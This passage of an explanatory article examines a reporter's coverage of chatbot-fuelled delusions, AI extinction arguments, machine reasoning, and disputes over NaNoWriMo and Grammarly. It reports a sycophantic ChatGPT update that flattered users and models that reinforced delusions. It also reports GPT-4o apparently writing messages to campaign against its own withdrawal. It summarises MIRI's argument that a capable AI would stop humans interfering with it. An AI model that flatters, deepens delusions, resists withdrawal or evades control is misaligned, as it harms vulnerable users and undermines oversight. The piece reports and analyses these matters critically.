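In the KQED interview, Klee complained that AI companies say little about these crises beyond vague references to "some kinds of risks" and never address the scale of the problem. After the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long exchanges. The admission struck Klee, who saw hours and hours of use as the common factor in all his cases. He didn't believe OpenAI's denial that it trains its models to keep people engaged.

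OpenAI's account of the April update only partly supports his claim. The company had rewarded the model for user approval, which isn't the same as rewarding it for the time users spent with it. But usage patterns were among the measures in the trial that led OpenAI to release the update.

OpenAI answered the complaint about scale on 27 October 2025 with *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cited the 0.07% figure alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed. That would be about 560,000 people a week.

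That figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. But OpenAI also classes isolated delusions as a milder sign, so the count may leave out the kind of person Klee wrote about, such as a calm man who thinks he is the Messiah. Among so many users, some would be manic or psychotic in any week whatever software they used, so the figure doesn't show that the software caused their symptoms.

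OpenAI also reported that clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers from its newer model, GPT-5, than from GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations, though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on what a good answer was. It claimed more than 95% reliability on a hard set of long conversations. In May 2026 it gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier warning signs so that the chatbot could detect a risk building over time. With these changes, OpenAI in effect admitted that Klee had been right to worry about long conversations.

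### Were these people ill already?

The most serious objection to Klee's reporting is that people prone to delusions have always based them on whatever is in their surroundings. Patients have believed that the radio or television was sending them messages, but no one concludes from this that television causes schizophrenia.

The case counts give this objection some support. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, collected cases of AI psychosis and found that the conversations had reinforced delusional beliefs, such as being in touch with the universe or a higher power, much as Klee had described in May. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) counts 43 cases, while Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* gives 49 and adds that about half of the people had earlier mental-health conditions. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*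 says "most" of them did. Lopez also lists mental illness among the strongest predictors of spiralism, along with heavy cannabis or psychedelic use and an interest in mysticism.

Prior illness matters a great deal, but a sizeable share of the people in RAND's collection had none on record. Some of them may have had an undiagnosed illness. RAND found too little evidence to determine how common chatbot delusions are or what causes them. A collection of reported cases is unlikely to answer either question, because it leaves out people who talked to chatbots for hours without harm.

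Chatbots also differ from television because they can reply. A newsreader doesn't agree with a frightened viewer who believes the news is about him, or supply further details. A June 2026 review in a psychiatry journal, described by TechRepublic, proposes that chatbots feed delusions by mirroring the user's language, making their replies increasingly personal, and endorsing beliefs that they ought to question. The review presents this as a hypothesis that still needs clinical testing. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Stevie Chancellor says that AI "can spark the downward spiral" but doesn't create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

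The best evidence that the software matters is that posts about the Spiral fell each time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about the Spiral after the first withdrawal, in August 2025. Users campaigned to get the model back, some with messages that GPT-4o had evidently written, and posts fell sharply again when OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026. A change of model should have made little difference if users had simply been bringing their beliefs to whichever chatbot was available.

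This evidence is about spiralism, which is mostly not psychosis, and a person can stop posting without having recovered. Some users clearly did recover. One had believed for six months that an AI might be conscious, but gave up the idea after replies from a newer Claude model cast doubt on ChatGPT's responses. However, TechRepublic reported in August 2026 that about half of the accounts Lopez had originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject.

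## What has he said about AI risk, machine thought and AI writing?

Klee's stories about delusions concern people chatbots have already harmed. He has also covered the fear that a future AI system could kill everyone, in a 2026 WIRED article headlined "The Latest AI Documentary Asks: Just How Scared Should We Be?" He gave his bluntest opinions about the technology in the KQED interview, where he said that a chatbot doesn't think. He has also reported on two disputes between writers and organisations that embraced AI.

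### The AI Doc

The documentary is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at Sundance in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks many experts what kind of world his child will grow up in. "Apocaloptimist" combines "apocalypse" and "optimist", and Roher tries to take both possibilities seriously.

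Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, gives the grimmest answer. Roher asks him whether AI will lead to the collapse of humanity. "Not the collapse," Yudkowsky replies. "The abrupt extermination." Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* quotes this exchange, along with a remark by Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, that he knows people working in AI who don't expect their children to reach high school. Because Harris is relaying the fears of unnamed people, his remark is weaker evidence than it sounds.

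Roher also interviews enthusiasts, such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, and critics with other worries. The journalist Karen Hao and the linguist Emily Bender talk about data centres that use huge amounts of electricity and water, some in regions prone to drought. Bender says that the usual way of talking about AI can "exclude and dehumanize the people it is already impacting", according to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*. The film ends with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who became a parent in 2025, says he isn't scared about a child growing up with AI, though he concedes that today's children will never be smarter than it.

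Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found that the film had more anxiety than technical rigour and offered little new, and recommended Hao's book on OpenAI instead.

The headline on Klee's article is poor evidence of how scared he is, since editors usually write headlines and this one attributes the question to the film. Kushner (2023), not Klee, wrote the feature on Yudkowsky that Rolling Stone published in September 2023, when Klee worked there. The feature, *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents*, contrasts Yudkowsky's expectation of doom with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope of immortality.

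### The argument about extinction

The argument that frightens Yudkowsky starts with the fact that companies train AI systems and can't simply write in the goals they want. If a system became far better than people at planning and solving problems, and its goals conflicted with ours, it would have a reason to stop people from interfering, and probably the means to do so.

MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026), a set of answers to questions the film raises, adds that such a system probably wouldn't think like a human or want what humans want. It would be dangerous because it could set goals, predict events and steer the world towards the outcomes it wanted. MIRI expects this ability to arrive soon, partly because AI has improved quickly over the past five years.

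People who build AI have also taken the possibility seriously. In 2023 leading figures in the field signed a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) reports that they kept it short because they didn't all agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive was one of the signatories, according to Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). The signatures alone don't show that the fear is justified.

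Bender complains partly that talk of future catastrophe can draw attention away from the people AI affects now. That is a fair criticism of press coverage, but it doesn't affect how likely the catastrophe is. The same data centre could strain a town's water supply this year and run a dangerous system later. A more direct objection is that the argument for catastrophe depends on several uncertain steps. A system might be brilliant at solving problems without having lasting goals of its own, or people might notice the trouble and shut it down in time.

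The people called doomers have heard these objections and are still worried. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with several of them, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for an MIT Technology Review package on correcting AI hype. Slower progress would count against MIRI's timetable, but it would only postpone the danger.

The flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 lends some support to one step of the argument. Flattery is far from extermination, but the company had trained and released a model that behaved in a way it didn't intend.

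### "It doesn't think"

In a KQED interview, Klee ended his account of AI delusions by advising users to recognise what a chatbot is and what it isn't. "It doesn't think. It doesn't think about you," he said, adding that it is not a person, a consciousness or a companion. Earlier in the interview he called "AI" "kind of like a misnomer" for large language models, which he described as "just these generative algorithms".

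This is sensible advice for someone who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him to save the universe, but as a description of the technology it treats three separate claims as one: that chatbots don't reason, that they aren't conscious and that they can't be companions.

The claim about reasoning was already doubtful when he made it. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By late 2026 AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics, including some famous ones. They had to find a series of steps, each following from the ones before, because there was no existing proof to copy. If such a proof is in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step.

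Saying that the model produces likely text describes how it arrives at the proof, but doesn't rule out reasoning, just as describing a mathematician's firing neurons wouldn't rule it out. The model's ability is uneven, as the Texas teacher who asked ChatGPT about his students' essays found out, and newer models also state falsehoods with confidence. But a system can reason well about one thing and badly about another, as people do.

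The word "misnomer" doesn't fit "artificial intelligence" well either. Since the 1950s researchers have used the term for machines that do things which take intelligence in people, including chess programs that nobody thought were conscious. Large language models easily meet that definition. Klee's better point is that the name encourages users to imagine somebody on the other end. He said that harmful relationships with chatbots begin with the sense that there is "some kind of consciousness or intelligence behind this". But he groups the two together, and a user who thinks there is intelligence behind the replies may be right and still have no good reason to think there is consciousness.

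Klee may well be right that ChatGPT isn't conscious, but he gave KQED no argument for it, and he is more certain than the evidence justifies. Being conscious means having experiences, and proving a theorem doesn't settle whether a system has any. Some philosophers think the right kind of information processing would be enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on, so a future model might qualify. Others think consciousness depends on a living body, in which case a model might prove theorems without feeling anything. Asking the chatbot doesn't help much, because it has learned from a lot of human writing about inner life and can produce more of it.

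When Klee says a chatbot can't be a companion, he seems to mean that a companion must care about you in return, which a chatbot without feelings can't do, so this claim depends on the one about consciousness. If a companion is just something people use for company, he is wrong, since plenty of people use chatbots that way. His practical warning doesn't depend on whether chatbots feel anything, because a man who confides only in ChatGPT can lose his wife and friends either way.

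Klee found it hard to keep to his own rule. He said that a chatbot will go along with esoteric questions "because it wants you to keep using it". Almost everyone uses this convenient shorthand, but it also shows why "it doesn't think" doesn't answer MIRI's argument, which depends on a system pursuing goals effectively, whether or not it feels anything.

### National Novel Writing Month

Discussing the use of AI for creative work, Klee told KQED about a man who makes Instagram videos in which he questions a chatbot about the Akashic Records, a supposed encyclopaedia of every supernatural event. Klee called this "laziness", though he allowed that the man had to think up the questions. He said he preferred old-school conspiracy theorists, who have to do all the work themselves, joking that "it needs to be homemade".

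Klee had reported on a more serious version of that complaint a year earlier, in a September 2024 article about National Novel Writing Month, or NaNoWriMo. The article appears on the Australian site The Story as "They wanted to let AI write a novel. Then the humans fought back." NaNoWriMo challenged people to write 50,000 words of a novel each November. It began in 1999 with 21 participants and grew to hundreds of thousands, and many hundreds of traditionally published novels started there, according to Publishers Weekly's *NaNoWriMo Nonprofit Shutters* (2025).

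That headline makes the organisation sound keener on AI than it was. On 31 August 2024 it posted a statement saying that it neither explicitly supported nor condemned any approach to writing, including the use of AI. The statement then caused trouble by claiming that "categorical condemnation" of AI had "classist and ableist undertones", as quoted in 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’*.

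The organisation argued that some writers can't afford to hire help with a book, and that some need extra help because of a disability. This is a reasonable case for software that checks spelling or comments on a draft, but a poor one for software that writes the draft, because drafting was the whole challenge. Aftermath's *You Don’t Need AI To Write A Novel* rejected the idea that AI was a matter of privilege.

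Other writers were angrier. Roxane Gay called the position "total bullshit" and told the organisation to admit it wanted the money, in a post reprinted in Literary Hub's *NaNoWriMo defends writing with AI and pisses off the whole internet* (2024). Disabled writers, whom the organisation said it was defending, objected too. The novelist Chuck Wendig attacked the statement on his blog, Terribleminds, in *NaNoWriMo Shits the Bed on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where one reader asked what you would accomplish by finishing a novel you hadn't written.

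Gay's suspicion about money had some basis. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 9/2/24 Fifth Scrollboard Outside Pixel, California* (2024) noted that a new sponsor, ProWritingAid, had added AI features to its writing software, though this doesn't prove that the sponsor influenced the statement. The writers Daniel José Older and Maureen Johnson resigned from the organisation's boards, and another sponsor, the writing platform Ellipsus, withdrew. The organisation softened the statement's wording and said it had been responding to bullying on its social media channels, but few critics were satisfied.

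A ban on AI would have been impossible to enforce. There was no prize, and since 2019 participants had "won" by typing in a word count that nobody checked. The writers wanted the organisation to take their side at a time when they believed AI companies were training models on pirated copies of their books.

On 31 March 2025, seven months after the statement, NaNoWriMo announced that it was closing. Ellipsus later wrote that "NaNo died because AI killed it," but the company markets itself to writers who dislike AI, so it has an interest in that explanation. Jane Friedman's *NaNoWriMo Shutting Down* reports that the interim director, Kilby Blades, attributed the closure to deficits in four of the previous six years and shrinking reserves. The organisation brought in just over $1 million a year from an event with hundreds of thousands of participants. It had also lost the trust of many volunteers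 over its handling of complaints about its forums, including allegations of child grooming. The deficits began years before the AI statement, so the statement can't have caused them, though it surely made donations harder to find.

### Grammarly's experts

In March 2026 Klee reported for WIRED on a lawsuit over Grammarly, a popular program that corrects people's writing. Its maker, Superhuman, had launched a feature called Expert Review in August 2025. Paying users could submit their work and get AI-generated comments "from the perspective" of a named expert. The experts included Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson, Steven Pinker and some much more obscure academics, living and dead. None appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

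The journalist Julia Angwin found out on a Monday night from the newsletter of another journalist, Casey Newton, who had discovered that he was one of the experts. She sued that Wednesday, 11 March, in federal court in New York. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) describes her surprise at becoming the lead plaintiff in a class action. Her 18-page complaint accuses Superhuman of using the names of journalists, authors, lawyers and editors without permission, according to ClassAction.org's *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* (2026). She also says the company violated her privacy.

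Superhuman at first defended the feature by saying that it referred to the experts "because their published works are publicly available" and only for educational purposes, according to Human2AI's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. That is a weak reply to Angwin's complaint, because the freedom to read her articles and describe how she writes doesn't entitle a company to put her name on advice she never gave and charge for it. The advice could also be bad, and a user who followed it would have reason to blame her.

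The company soon withdrew the tool. In mid-March the suit was still a proposed class action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026), so a judge would have to approve the class before Angwin could represent the other writers. Withdrawing the tool protects the writers from now on but doesn't settle whether Superhuman owes them anything for the months when it was selling their names.
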